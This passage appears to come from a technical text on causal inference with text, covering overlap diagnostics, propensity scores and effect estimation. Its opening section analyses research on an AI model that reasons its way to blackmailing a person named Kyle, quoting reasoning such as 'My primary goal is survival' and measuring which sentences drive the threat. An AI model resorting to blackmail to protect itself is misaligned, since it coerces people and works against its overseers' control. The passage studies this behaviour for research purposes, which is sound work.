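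importance = D_KL( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

importance++ = D_KL( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

The first formula requires only the replacement sentence to differ from the original, while the second requires the idea to be absent from the rest of the chain. All types of sentence in the blackmail scenario looked about equally important under the first formula. Under the second, sentences that form a plan stood out, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Those statements also disappeared after roughly one to four resamples, so Macar and colleagues doubt that they drive the blackmail.

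The second measure selects chains by whether the deleted idea returns in what the model writes after the edit. This inflates the score for planning sentences, because a chain that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle will seldom end in a threat, whatever the effect of the deleted sentence. The low score for survival statements is more convincing, because even chains without such a statement led to blackmail about as often.

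### What a resampled sentence changes

Resampling restores overlap by using only sentences that the model writes at that point. It also removes confounding by the earlier text, which is identical in every sample. Off-target change within the sentence is still a problem, because the researcher selects sentences by their meaning, and sentences that share the selected meaning may also share other content.

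One resampled sentence in the blackmail scenario, "However, that's speculative," comes directly after the idea that Kyle's lover might have his passcode and rejects it. The foreign sentence "But I'm not sure" also counts as doubt, but it isn't an objection to a specific plan.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. From a certain point, a model resorts to blackmail 60% of the time if its next sentence expresses no doubt. Of the sentences that do express doubt, 80% object to the blackmail plan and reduce the rate to 20%. The other 20% are vague and leave it at 60%. The average rate after a resampled expression of doubt is

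0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%

Resampling gives an effect of −32 percentage points, which is the effect of doubt as this model usually expresses it. Inserting "But I'm not sure" gives zero, which is the effect of vague doubt. The inserted sentence has no effect in this example because it is so vague, and the model can disregard it without any error correction.

Macar and colleagues tried to make foreign sentences more natural by having an AI agent write them with access to the token probabilities. These sentences still had weaker effects than resampled ones. The researchers infer that matching the model's distribution matters more than the probability of individual tokens. Differences in content would also explain the result, because a highly probable sentence can still contain no objection to the plan. A more direct test would sort the resampled sentences by the objections they contain and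 compare the vague ones with equally vague handwritten sentences.

The filter for meaning can also let in sentences that don't belong. The "consequences" group includes the resampled sentence "Is there an action required for that?", which is about whether an email needs a reply. Human readers could check the selected sentences, but they would still have to decide how much extra content to allow.

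Resampling also can estimate effects only at points where the model sometimes writes the intended kind of sentence. If a model never raises ethical concerns while planning blackmail, its own samples can't show what effect such concerns would have. Inserting a handwritten sentence still gives an estimate in that case, but only of the effect of inserting that sentence.

Sometimes a researcher needs that effect. Jia and Mu point out that tool outputs, retrieved documents and reports from other AI agents can all introduce mistakes that the model didn't make into its reasoning. A developer who wants to know whether a false tool result will mislead the model needs to measure its tendency to ignore foreign text. A developer who hopes to prevent blackmail by automatically inserting "But is that ethical?" should rely on the near-zero result for foreign sentences, even if the same words work well when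 the model writes them itself.

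## Detecting missing overlap in text

Edited notes can't be used to estimate propensity scores. If an auditor makes a male and a female version of every vignette, the sexes are perfectly balanced for every complaint, even prostate trouble. Checking overlap requires a separate collection of natural texts, some with the target attribute and some without, from the setting that the audit should describe.

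### Plotting propensity scores

To estimate propensity scores, the researcher hides the target attribute, here the patient's sex, in each natural note and trains a classifier to predict it from the remaining text. "Male", "she" and first names must be hidden. "Prostate" should stay, because it belongs to the remaining text, and the aim is to measure how strongly that text predicts sex. The usual plot shows a histogram of the estimated scores for each group on the same axis. Overlap is missing at scores where only one group has notes.

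The plot's reliability depends on the classifier. A crude classifier may miss the clues and give nearly every note a score around 0.5, while an overfitted one pushes its training notes towards 0 and 1. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, point out that this visual check has no known error rate. The most extreme estimated score can also be far from the true one, even when the model has the right form.

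They propose an upper confidence bound instead. Strict overlap with bound η means that

η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η for every X

and their method estimates how large η could be. It trains a classifier on one part of the data and computes the bound from the other part, so the bound is valid however poor the classifier is. A low value is strong evidence that overlap is missing, but a high value doesn't show that overlap is good. No method could guarantee that without further assumptions, because a few notes with scores near zero might never turn up in the sample.

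Lei and colleagues tried this on a well-known study of a job-training program with 185 trainees. When they used 15,992 people from a general population survey as the comparison group, the bound on η was 0.0026. With groups this unequal in size, η could be at most about 0.011 even under random assignment, so overlap was less than a quarter of what it could have been. With the study's own randomized comparison group, the same test detected no shortfall.

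*Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024) proposes a test whose null hypothesis is that there is a serious overlap problem, so rejecting it indicates that any problem is mild or absent. The test needs only a few of the most extreme scores, but with text those scores presumably still have to come from a good classifier.

### Extreme weights and effective sample size

Many estimators weight each text by the inverse probability of the attribute value it has, which is 1/e(X) for a woman's note and 1/(1 − e(X)) for a man's. A woman's note with a score of 0.01 therefore counts as 100 notes. The effective sample size summarizes how much such weights cost:

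n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals the actual number of texts when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when a single text dominates. Suppose 99 notes have a weight of 2 and one has a weight of 100. Then

n_eff = (99 × 2 + 100)² / (99 × 2² + 100²) = 88,804 / 10,396 ≈ 8.5

One unusual note has reduced a sample of 100 to the equivalent of fewer than nine.

This diagnostic can miss even a complete failure of overlap, because only texts that occur in the data have weights. In the earlier archive of 200 notes, the propensity score was 0.3 for chest pain and 0.7 for abdominal pain, which gives an effective sample size of 168. Adding the ten men with prostate trouble raises it to 175, although overlap fails completely for those ten notes. Their propensity score is 0, so each gets a weight of 1/(1 − 0) = 1, the smallest possible, and the women who would need enormous weights aren't in the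 data.

Stabilizing the weights partly solves this problem. It multiplies each weight by its group's share of the data, so the weights should average 1 within each group. For the women in the enlarged archive, they average only 0.95, because 10 of the 210 notes have no female counterpart. *Impact of Near-Positivity Violations on IPTW-Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* lists a mean far from 1 as a warning sign, along with extreme or highly variable weights. However, a misspecified propensity model can also shift the mean, and few people would worry about a mean of 0.95.

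Methods that choose weights to make the groups' average features match exactly can hide missing overlap. *Covariate association eliminating weights* acknowledges that its own method's estimates generally have small variance, even when the data contain little information about the effect and the estimate relies almost entirely on extrapolation.

Lei and colleagues calculate effective sample size more conservatively, by multiplying the number of observations by the largest η for which strict overlap holds. In a collection of 10,000 notes, if one kind of note has a score of 0.001, the effective sample size is 10, even if every other note has a score of 0.5. This is a worst-case figure, while the weight formula describes the whole sample.

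### What strict overlap implies for a classifier

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that strict overlap limits how well any classifier can predict the attribute. The best possible classifier picks the more probable value for each text. It is right with probability e(X) or 1 − e(X), whichever is larger, and neither can exceed 1 − η. Therefore

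accuracy ≤ 1 − η

If strict overlap holds with η = 0.1, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time. A classifier that predicts the hidden sex of unseen notes with 95% accuracy therefore shows that strict overlap at 0.1 fails in that collection, even if it isn't the best classifier possible. Low accuracy doesn't show that overlap holds, because a better classifier might exceed 90%. The researcher should also use equal numbers of men's and women's notes, because always guessing "female" is 95% accurate in a collection that is 95% female.

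A classifier can beat chance even when overlap is excellent, so it is a mistake to check only whether it does. With 10,000 notes, an accuracy of 52% is clearly better than guessing, yet it is compatible with η = 0.48, which is excellent overlap. Lei and colleagues make the same criticism of tests for whether two groups have identical distributions, because these tests can reject even when every propensity score lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

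### Why long texts rarely pass

Let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of the rest of the text in the two groups. For groups of equal size, D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap implies

D_KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) ≤ (1 − 2η) × |ln(η / (1 − η))|

For η = 0.1, the limit is 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.76 nats, where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the text, but the divergence itself accumulates from token to token:

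D_KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) = Σₖ E₁[ D_KL( P₁(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁) ‖ P₀(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁) ) ]

Here E₁ is the average over texts with the attribute. The term for token k is the information it adds about the attribute beyond what the earlier tokens already gave, and it can't be negative. A note of 200 tokens therefore has an average allowance of

1.76 / 200 ≈ 0.009 nats per token

That is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 56.6% of the time. For a 2,000-token note, the allowance is a tenth as large.

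Texts easily exceed this limit, even when no single clue looks suspicious, because the effects of weak clues multiply. With groups of equal size and η = 0.1, the rest of a text may be at most nine times as probable in one group as in the other. Suppose a note contains ten independent clues, such as an occupation or a medication, each 1.3 times as common in women's notes as in men's. Together they make the note 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8 times as probable for a woman, which gives a propensity score of 0.93, above the limit of 0.9.

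Strict overlap also limits how much the groups' average feature values can differ. Suppose a researcher describes each note by 200 uncorrelated features, scaled so that each has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Another bound from D'Amour and colleagues implies that, under strict overlap at η = 0.1, the gap between the groups' means, averaged across features, can be no more than about 0.19 standard deviations. With 20,000 such features, the limit is 0.019. The bound is looser when features are highly correlated, as many text features are.

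A long text can still satisfy overlap if few of its words depend on the attribute. If the patient's sex affects a note only through the complaint and the age, overlap in those two is enough, because the other words add no information about sex. Random assignment gives a stronger guarantee. If an auditor writes sex-neutral vignettes and fills in the sex by coin toss, the propensity score is 0.5 at any text length, at least within the audit's own data. Clinicians know the patient's sex as they write, so their free text has no such guarantee.

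### How much trimming can leave

Trimming drops the texts whose scores lie outside the range from η to 1 − η. A classifier's error rate limits how many can remain. Let K be the share of texts that trimming keeps. On each of these, even the best classifier errs with probability at least η, so they alone contribute K × η to its overall error rate:

error rate ≥ K × η, and therefore K ≤ error rate / η

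If a classifier predicts the attribute with 99% accuracy and the researcher wants η = 0.1, trimming can keep at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 10% of the texts. This limit agrees with a proposition proved by D'Amour and colleagues, which uses the error rate of the best possible classifier. Any real classifier errs at least as often, so using its error rate gives a valid limit, though it may be too high.

The true share of remaining texts can be much smaller than the 10% limit. It reaches 10% only if every remaining text has a score of exactly 0.1 or 0.9 and the classifier makes no mistakes on the others. If all the errors came from texts with a score of 0.5, only 2% of texts would remain. Estimating the error rate precisely also requires a large test set. If the classifier makes two mistakes on 200 notes, its true error rate could be about 3%, which would raise the limit to about 30%.

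### Telling originals from edits

To check the editing procedure, the researcher can hide the target attribute in both the original and edited notes, then train a different classifier to tell them apart. This requires only the audit's own texts. High accuracy means that the editing left detectable traces, such as longer sentences or corrected typos, and the words that most influence the classifier help identify them. The accuracy limit of 1 − η applies here too, with "edited" in place of the target attribute. An accuracy of 99% would mean that originals and edits barely overlap in style.

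The originals should include notes about both men and women. If all the originals describe men and all the edits describe women, the classifier can identify an edit from a single "her" that the hiding step missed. Both versions of a vignette also have to be in the training data or both in the test data. Otherwise the classifier may match a test note to its other version in the training data and give it that version's label, which is always wrong.

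A classifier that tries to distinguish original notes from edited ones can't detect contradictions involving the edited word if that word is hidden. If a script changes "male" to "female" in a prostate record and the researcher then hides that word, the two versions are identical. The classifier would score exactly 50% on a hundred such pairs, even if twenty of them described impossible patients. A classifier trained on natural notes to predict the hidden word would detect those twenty, because it would give "female" a probability near zero.

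Another option is to leave the sex visible and compare edited women's notes with real ones. This can expose contradictions, but it also detects legitimate differences. In the earlier archive, 70% of the men and 30% of the women have chest pain. Even flawless female versions of the men's notes would mention chest pain more often than real women's notes do, and a classifier could distinguish the two sets with 70% accuracy from that complaint alone.

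### Likelihood under a reference model

The diagnostics so far describe collections of notes, which may differ greatly from what the audited model learned from. Researchers who can't see the training data often use perplexity as a substitute. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σₖ ln p(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. If the audited model's probabilities aren't available, an auditor can use an open model's probabilities instead, assuming both models were trained on similar texts.

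Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked perplexity against training data. They altered a set of true and false statements with changes such as typos, stray punctuation, translation and Yoda's inverted word order from *Star Wars*. For each version of the set, they compared perplexity under OLMo, an open model, with how often the version's six-token sequences occur in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. The correlation was −0.69. This supports using perplexity to rank whole sets of texts, but it is weaker evidence for using it on single vignettes, because the correlation is based on only twelve averages.

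The evidence on individual texts is more mixed. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text gets a more suspicious score than a familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. For an English-to-French translation model, scoring texts by the perplexity of their translations gave AUROCs from 45% on legal texts to 91% on IT texts, with an average of 72%. This test is indirect because perplexity is measured on the model's output, not on the unfamiliar text itself.

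Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the perplexity of a summarizer's own summaries could be used to detect unfamiliar input. The summarizer was trained on BBC articles. The detection score averaged 64%, but for CNN and Daily Mail articles it was 42%, which is worse than guessing. This may be because a model can respond to unfamiliar input with a confident stock answer, which has low perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues mention a summarizer of this kind that responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Their own method instead uses the model's internal representations of the input. It averaged 99% on summarization but only 75% on translation, so its performance varies by task.

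Perplexity has another bias when a language model does the editing. According to *Detecting the Machine* (2026), GPT-2 and similar reference models assign systematically lower perplexity to model-written text than to human text. A filter that drops high-perplexity texts could therefore discard clinicians' hurried notes and keep the model's polished rewrites.

Formal human prose is also easy to predict, and in *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a detector that used raw likelihood tended to mistake it for machine text. Comparing each text's likelihood with its likelihood under a model tuned on human writing largely fixed this. The AUROC for distinguishing machine text from *New York Times* articles rose from 0.838 to 0.992. An auditor can similarly compare a vignette's perplexity with that of ordinary notes of the same type and length instead of using a universal cutoff.

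### Comparing the two versions directly

For a one-word edit, the total log-likelihood is more useful than the average. The propensity score depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, so

ln[ e(X) / (1 − e(X)) ] = ln p(female version) − ln p(male version)

Strict overlap at η = 0.1 requires this difference to stay within ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of zero. Suppose a reference model makes the female version of a 200-token prostate record 5,000 times less probable than the male version. The difference is then 8.5 nats, and the propensity score is 0.0002. But averaged over 200 tokens, the difference is only 0.043 nats per token, so perplexity would rise by about 4%, say from 12.0 to 12.5, which is easy to miss.

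The comparison works only when the two versions share nearly all their words, because adding a sentence makes a text much less probable in total, whatever the sentence says. The result also describes overlap in the reference model's training texts, and overlap in a hospital's notes, for example, could differ.

### Familiar text is not always well handled

Unusual text can still cause no trouble. In their main experiment, Haller and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. The classifiers generally did worse as the statements' perplexity rose, but the decline varied greatly between models. On the set of simple statements, the standardized slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B.

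Results also varied between topics. Questions about electrical engineering began with higher perplexity than those about US history, but the classifiers' accuracy on them fell less when the researchers changed the wording. The classifiers sometimes did worse on topics with long sentences, which may explain part of the difference. Separating true from false statements also doesn't guarantee a sensible triage level. Still, the results suggest that high-perplexity texts should be read before deciding whether to drop them.

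The opposite mistake is to trust a text because it is fluent. Translating the statements into French or Spanish didn't measurably raise their perplexity, but it reduced the classifiers' accuracy more than the other changes did. Negating the statements reversed which ones were true without changing their perplexity. A vignette could likewise say that a patient has never had surgery and later that her appendix was removed in 2015. Both sentences are ordinary, and a modest rise in perplexity wouldn't reveal the conflict.

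### Searching the training corpus

Where the corpus is public, researchers can look for the text itself. Haller and colleagues used a search tool called Infini-gram to count every six-token sequence of a statement in Dolma. If c(gᵢ) is the count for sequence gᵢ and m the number of sequences, their score is

score = ln( (1/m) × Σ c(gᵢ) )

Their main conclusions held when they used this score instead of perplexity. But one very common phrase can dominate the score. If one of a text's 100 sequences occurs 10,000 times and the others never occur, the text gets the same score as one whose sequences all occur 100 times.

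Exact counts also miss paraphrases and contradictions. If "59-year-old female" is on the first line of a vignette and "enlarged prostate" is on the fourth, the two phrases never fall within the same six tokens, so each may have a high count despite the contradiction. Searching for whole documents that mention both would be more informative, but someone would have to read them, because in many the patient with the enlarged prostate would be the woman's husband. A pretraining corpus also excludes data from the later stages of training. Hofmann and colleagues cite these multiple stages as one reason it is unclear what counts as a large model's training distribution.

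### Disagreement between retrained copies

If the training data determine a model's response to an edit, copies trained on the same data from different random seeds should respond alike. A researcher can train several copies and calculate

spread = standard deviation across copies of [f(x′) − f(x)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five copies of a model raise the urgency score of an ordinary vignette by 1 to 3 points when the patient's sex is changed, but shift the score of the prostate record by anywhere from −10 to 40 points. The training data evidently contain little information about the second case. Hooker and Mentch's neural networks disagreed in a similar way on combinations that were missing from their data.

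Comparing the outputs of separately pretrained copies of a model is the most direct of the tests for training support, but the least practical, because few auditors can pretrain even one large model. Repeating only the final fine-tuning takes less compute, but the copies may then agree just because they share the same pretraining. Copies can also disagree about ordinary texts that are borderline, so a fair test compares edited texts with unedited ones on which the copies' outputs are equally close to the borderline.

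### Which diagnostic tests which condition

None of these methods checks overlap, training support and feasibility together. Automatic checks are weakest for feasibility, so someone also needs to read a sample of the edits.

| Diagnostic | Overlap | Training support | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity score plot | Yes, if the classifier is good | No | No |
| Extreme weights and effective sample size | Rare combinations only; can miss impossible ones | No | No |
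| Classifier on natural texts | High accuracy proves a failure; low accuracy proves nothing | No | No |
| Originals against edits, attribute hidden | Only in style, within the audit's own texts | No | Finds traces of editing, but not contradictions |
| Log-likelihood difference between versions | Yes, among the reference model's training texts | No | No |
| Perplexity | No | Roughly, and better for sets than for single texts | May flag garbled text, but not fluent contradictions |
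| Corpus search | Only if it finds whole documents of both kinds | Yes, for exact phrases in public data | No |
| Retrained copies | No | Yes, for the stages of training that the researcher repeats | No |

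## Adjusting for text without removing overlap

A short list of words is enough to hide a patient's sex, but no such list captures politeness, humility or a positive tone. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to estimate the effect of such an attribute from texts that people have already written. Polite emails may also differ from rude ones in subject and length, so a plain comparison mixes these effects together. Adjusting for the whole text would remove the confounding, but the whole text also reveals whether the email is polite. If W is the whole text, then for every email

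Pr(Z = 1 | W) = 0 or 1

No polite email has a rude counterpart with the same words, so overlap fails everywhere.

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) calls this violation apparent because a researcher doesn't need to adjust for every word. Words that only make an email polite aren't confounders. Among emails that match in everything else that affects the outcome, some can still be polite and others rude.

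### Splitting the text

Gui and Veitch divide a text into three parts. In an email asking for a refund, "please" and "thank you" depend only on the writer's politeness, and the name of the product depends only on the subject. An apology for sending the receipt late depends on both, because a rude writer wouldn't apologize and an email about something else wouldn't mention a receipt. Call these parts W_attribute, W_other and W_both. The estimand is the controlled direct effect:

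CDE = E[ E(Y | W_both, W_other, set Z = 1) − E(Y | W_both, W_other, set Z = 0) | Z = 1 ]

This is how much the outcome would change, on average over polite emails, if the writer's politeness changed but W_both and W_other stayed the same. It leaves out any effect that politeness has through the apology.

This effect is identifiable from observed emails if three conditions hold. The text must contain every common cause of the attribute and the outcome, arranged as in the three-part split. Overlap must hold given W_both and W_other, even though it fails given the whole text. Finally, readers must perceive the attribute that the writer intended.

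Nobody knows which words belong to which part, so Gui and Veitch instead adjust for two predictions, Q(0, W) and Q(1, W), where Q(z, W) is the expected outcome for a text W when the attribute has the value z. Once z is fixed, W_attribute adds no information about the outcome, so the two predictions depend only on the other two parts.

An invented example shows why this pair is enough. Of 100 emails about refunds, 80 are polite. The company answers 50% of the polite refund emails and 40% of the rude ones within two weeks. Of 100 emails about fraud, 20 are polite, and the company answers 80% of the polite ones and 70% of the rude ones. Overall, it answers 56% of polite emails and 64% of rude ones, so politeness seems to reduce the chance of an answer by 8 points. Every refund email has the pair (0.4, 0.5) and every fraud email has (0.7, 0.8). Comparing emails with the same pair gives the correct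 effect, an increase of 10 points. The propensity scores given the pair are 0.8 and 0.2, so overlap holds. If two subjects had the same pair, we could combine them, because a difference in subject can't confound the comparison if it doesn't affect the outcome.

Predicting Q(0, W) for a polite email is the difficult part because nobody has observed a rude email with those words. The prediction has to come from rude emails that are similar in other ways, and it is meaningful only if the three-part split is right.

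### From predictions to an estimate

Gui and Veitch train DistilBERT, a small language model, to make both predictions. One output layer learns from texts with the attribute and another from texts without it, which prevents the network from ignoring the attribute. A third layer predicts the attribute during training, to discourage the network from discarding information about confounders. They then estimate the propensity score ê from the two predictions alone and calculate

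estimate = (1/n₁) × [ Σ_polite (Yᵢ − Q̂₀ᵢ) − Σ_rude (êᵢ / (1 − êᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − Q̂₀ᵢ) ]

where n₁ is the number of polite emails and Q̂₀ᵢ the predicted outcome for a rude version of email i. The sum over polite emails compares each outcome with that prediction. The sum over rude emails corrects for errors in the predictions, and gives more weight to rude emails that resemble polite ones.

This correction makes the estimate less sensitive to a poor outcome model. For the usual confidence intervals to be valid, the prediction error only has to shrink faster than 1/n^¼, rather than faster than 1/√n as it would without the correction. Halving the error takes 4 times as many texts at the rate 1/√n, but 16 times as many at 1/n^¼, so the corrected estimate can use a model that learns much more slowly.

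Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, comparing five-star reviews with one- and two-star reviews. They simulated an outcome that also depended on whether the product was a CD. The table shows the results for a true effect of 1. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Noise | Confounding | Bias, predictions only | Bias, corrected | Coverage, predictions only | Coverage, corrected |
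|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0% | 57% |
| Low | High | 0.376 | 0.059 | 0% | 84% |
| High | Low | 0.563 | 0.088 | 0% | 87% |
| High | High | 0.548 | 0.049 | 0% | 80% |

Without adjustment, the bias was about 1.07 under low confounding and 2.14 under high confounding. Results were similar when the true effect was zero, except that the correction slightly increased the bias when noise and confounding were both low.

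Coverage still fell well short of 95%. Gui and Veitch attribute this to errors in the outcome model. In two of the settings, coverage reached almost 95% among the 50 simulated datasets with the most accurate predictions. A researcher with real data couldn't identify these datasets without knowing the true expected outcomes. The choice of propensity model also mattered more than the theory suggests. A nearest-neighbor method satisfies the theory's conditions, but its intervals contained the true effect at most 39% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression did about as well as the best method.

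Gui and Veitch also reanalyzed complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to receive a response within 15 days. After adjustment, they were 20 points more likely to receive one (confidence interval 17 to 23), a change of almost 24 points. The adjusted estimate fits most people's intuitions, but the true effect is unknown.

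### Natural and isolated effects

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish two quantities that a researcher might want. The natural effect compares texts with and without an attribute as they occur, so it includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. Funny film scripts, for example, also tend to be more optimistic. The isolated effect gives the rest of the text, X, the same distribution P* in both groups:

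isolated effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], with X drawn from P*

This is the average treatment effect if P* is the distribution in the whole corpus, and the effect on the treated if P* is the distribution among texts with the attribute.

*A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) points out that different people need different effects. A social media company deciding which posts to promote needs the natural effect, because it doesn't matter to the company why posts with some feature attract readers. An author who can choose every phrase needs the isolated effect. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know whether a triage model rates its female patients as less urgent overall needs the natural effect, while an auditor who wants to know whether the model responds to sex needs the isolated one.

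Lin and colleagues consider texts that researchers assign to readers at random, as often happens when people label data. Random assignment prevents differences between readers from confounding the comparison, but the rest of the text can still confound it. To adjust for the rest of the text, a researcher has to represent it, perhaps with counts of word categories or an embedding, and anything the representation omits may bias the estimate.

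### Fidelity against overlap

Two measures describe how well a representation works. Let g be the outcome predicted from the attribute and the representation. For the average treatment effect, let w be 1/e for a text with the attribute and −1/(1 − e) for a text without it, where e is the propensity score given the representation. Then

fidelity: σ² = E[(Y − g)²]

overlap: ν² = E[w²]

Smaller values of σ² and ν² are better. If every text has the same propensity score e, ν² = 1/[e(1 − e)], which is 4 when e is 0.5, about 11 when it is 0.1, and about 101 when it is 0.01. A detailed representation usually predicts the outcome better, which lowers σ², but it also predicts the attribute better, which raises ν². Lin and colleagues call this the fidelity-overlap trade-off. The strict-overlap bounds for long texts point to the same problem.

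The bias from omitted information has a limit:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

C_Y measures how much the omitted information would improve the outcome predictions, and C_D how much it would change the weights. The researcher has to choose both values, because the information is missing. The robustness value shows how large their product can be before the sign of the effect is in doubt:

robustness value = |estimate| / (σ × ν)

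Suppose the estimate is 2, σ is 5 and ν is 4, so the robustness value is 0.1. If C_Y and C_D are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the bias is at most 1.8. The effect is then between 0.2 and 3.8, ignoring sampling error. If both were 0.4, the bias could be as large as 3.2 and the effect could be negative.

A high robustness value doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The estimate is in the numerator of the robustness value, so confounding that inflates the estimate can also raise the robustness value. A correct estimate of zero always has a robustness value of zero.

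Lin and colleagues first tested these measures on Amazon reviews. They simulated helpfulness votes from ten categories in a psychological dictionary, such as words about the home and online slang. They treated one category as the attribute and adjusted for two to nine of the others. With a linear outcome, estimates generally approached the true effect as they added categories. Fidelity improved by more than overlap worsened, so the robustness value rose. With a nonlinear outcome, adjusting for more of the text could make the estimate worse. The robustness value for online slang was steady up to six categories and then fell sharply. At about the same point, the estimate began to move away from the true effect, although its confidence interval still contained the true value.

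The other experiment used Reddit posts by people taking either semaglutide or tirzepatide, both weight-loss drugs. The outcome was whether they had lost more than 5% of their weight, and a clinical trial supplied the benchmark. Almost every representation gave an estimate in the right direction, but every confidence interval contained both zero and the trial's result. An embedding called MPNet had much worse overlap than the other representations. Reducing it to 200 dimensions improved its overlap and moved its estimate inside the trial's confidence interval.

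The two highest robustness values came from a representation based on word categories and from seven health-related attributes that GPT-3.5 had extracted from the posts. The word-category representation also gave the estimate closest to the trial's. To judge whether its robustness value was high enough, Lin and colleagues removed information they knew was relevant, such as the category for exercise, and calculated the resulting C_Y and C_D. Omissions of that size would not have reversed the sign of the point estimate, but this doesn't resolve the sampling uncertainty. The experiment is also only an indirect test for text attributes, because the drug affected the patients' weight directly and the posts merely recorded which drug they took.

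### Keeping only a few words

Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, look for a small set of words that contains the confounders. The treatment in their problem is outside the text. For example, doctors decide whether to give a patient intravenous fluids, and the clinical notes record reasons for that decision. The notes needn't determine the treatment, but irrelevant words can make the estimated propensity scores extreme.

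Their method weights each word and learns to predict the treatment and the outcome from the weighted words, with a penalty for using many of them. A second penalty applies if the errors in the two predictions are related. Under the paper's assumptions, related errors show that the selected words are insufficient, but the words may be insufficient even if the errors are unrelated.

Zhang and Cai simulated treatments and outcomes from infection-related words in real intensive-care notes. Selecting words reduced the share of propensity scores below 0.03 or above 0.97 from 31.0% with CausalBERT, which used the whole note, to 10.7%. The bias of inverse-probability weighting fell from 1.393 to 0.704. Another method, DIVA, had extreme scores for only 1.5% of notes, but its bias was 0.936. Good overlap can mean that a representation has lost the confounders, and in the extreme case, adjusting for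 nothing gives perfect overlap.

In a further test, Zhang and Cai spread the confounding across the whole note. Selecting words then raised the weighting bias from 0.134 to 0.288, even though the effective sample size improved slightly. Anyone choosing between the estimates by overlap diagnostics alone would have picked the worse one.

The method would need changes to work when the treatment is an attribute of the text itself. It favors words that predict the treatment, so for politeness it would probably select "please" and "thank you" and recreate the original dilemma.

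### Removing the attribute from an embedding

Another option is to generate texts that differ in the attribute and then adjust for side effects. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. They strengthen one feature, such as one related to civility in comments at council meetings, while the model writes. They then compare the 20% of texts in which the feature is strongest with the 20% in which it is weakest.

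Embeddings of these texts predicted the group almost perfectly, so adjusting for them would remove overlap. Feldman and colleagues therefore subtract from each embedding coordinate xⱼ the part that the attribute predicts:

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − E[xⱼ | Z]

Adjusting for the result of the subtraction provably leaves a bias of at most 2Lδ. δ is the largest difference between the two groups that remains in the rest of the text after adjustment, and L is how sharply the outcome can respond to such a difference. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, subtraction produced substantially less bias than using the full embeddings.

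However, subtraction also removes average differences in the confounders. In the earlier archive, men's records mention chest pain more often than women's, and this alone produced a gap between the sexes. Suppose x is 1 if a record mentions chest pain and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each sex's average from x gives x̃, which averages zero for both sexes. A linear adjustment for x̃ therefore can't correct for the different complaints, and the estimated sex effect is −16 points, the same as in the plain comparison. A nonlinear adjustment doesn't help either, because x̃ takes different values for men and women and so reveals the patient's sex.

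Feldman and colleagues limit this danger by producing versions in both groups from each starting text, which balances the topics. But if strengthening civility also makes comments longer, subtraction removes the average difference in length and may leave the effect of length in the estimate. Their simulations couldn't detect this problem because they generated the outcomes from the embeddings after subtraction, so the removed differences had no effect on the outcomes.

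### Using the generator's internal representation

In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) take the representation directly from the language model that writes the text, in their case Llama 3. If the text already exists, they prompt the model to repeat it exactly. They then train a neural network to learn a "deconfounder", a compact summary of the features, other than the attribute, that affect the outcome, and estimate the propensity score from it.

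They need the attribute and the confounding features to be separable, meaning that neither is a function of the other. A candidate's military background and education could meet this condition in a political biography, because a writer can add or remove the military background without changing the education. A patient's sex and prostate trouble do not meet it, because the complaint determines the sex.

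Imai and Nakamura report that their method had smaller errors than Gui and Veitch's in simulations based on candidate biographies, and that its confidence intervals had the intended coverage. Tierney and colleagues object that identification depends on an untestable assumption about the number of dimensions in the model's representation. Imai and Nakamura do assume that the confounders have far fewer dimensions than the text, but they offer diagnostics for possible failures of separability.

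### A benchmark from human edits

Tierney and colleagues avoid learned representations. One group of people wrote arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, either with or without intellectual humility, which includes respecting other views and admitting uncertainty. A second group edited each argument to reverse its humility while keeping everything else the same. A third group rated the results, giving 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts. They estimate the effect of humility as the average difference in ratings between the humble and non-humble versions of the same argument. Humility made arguments seem less aggressive but also less informative and persuasive.

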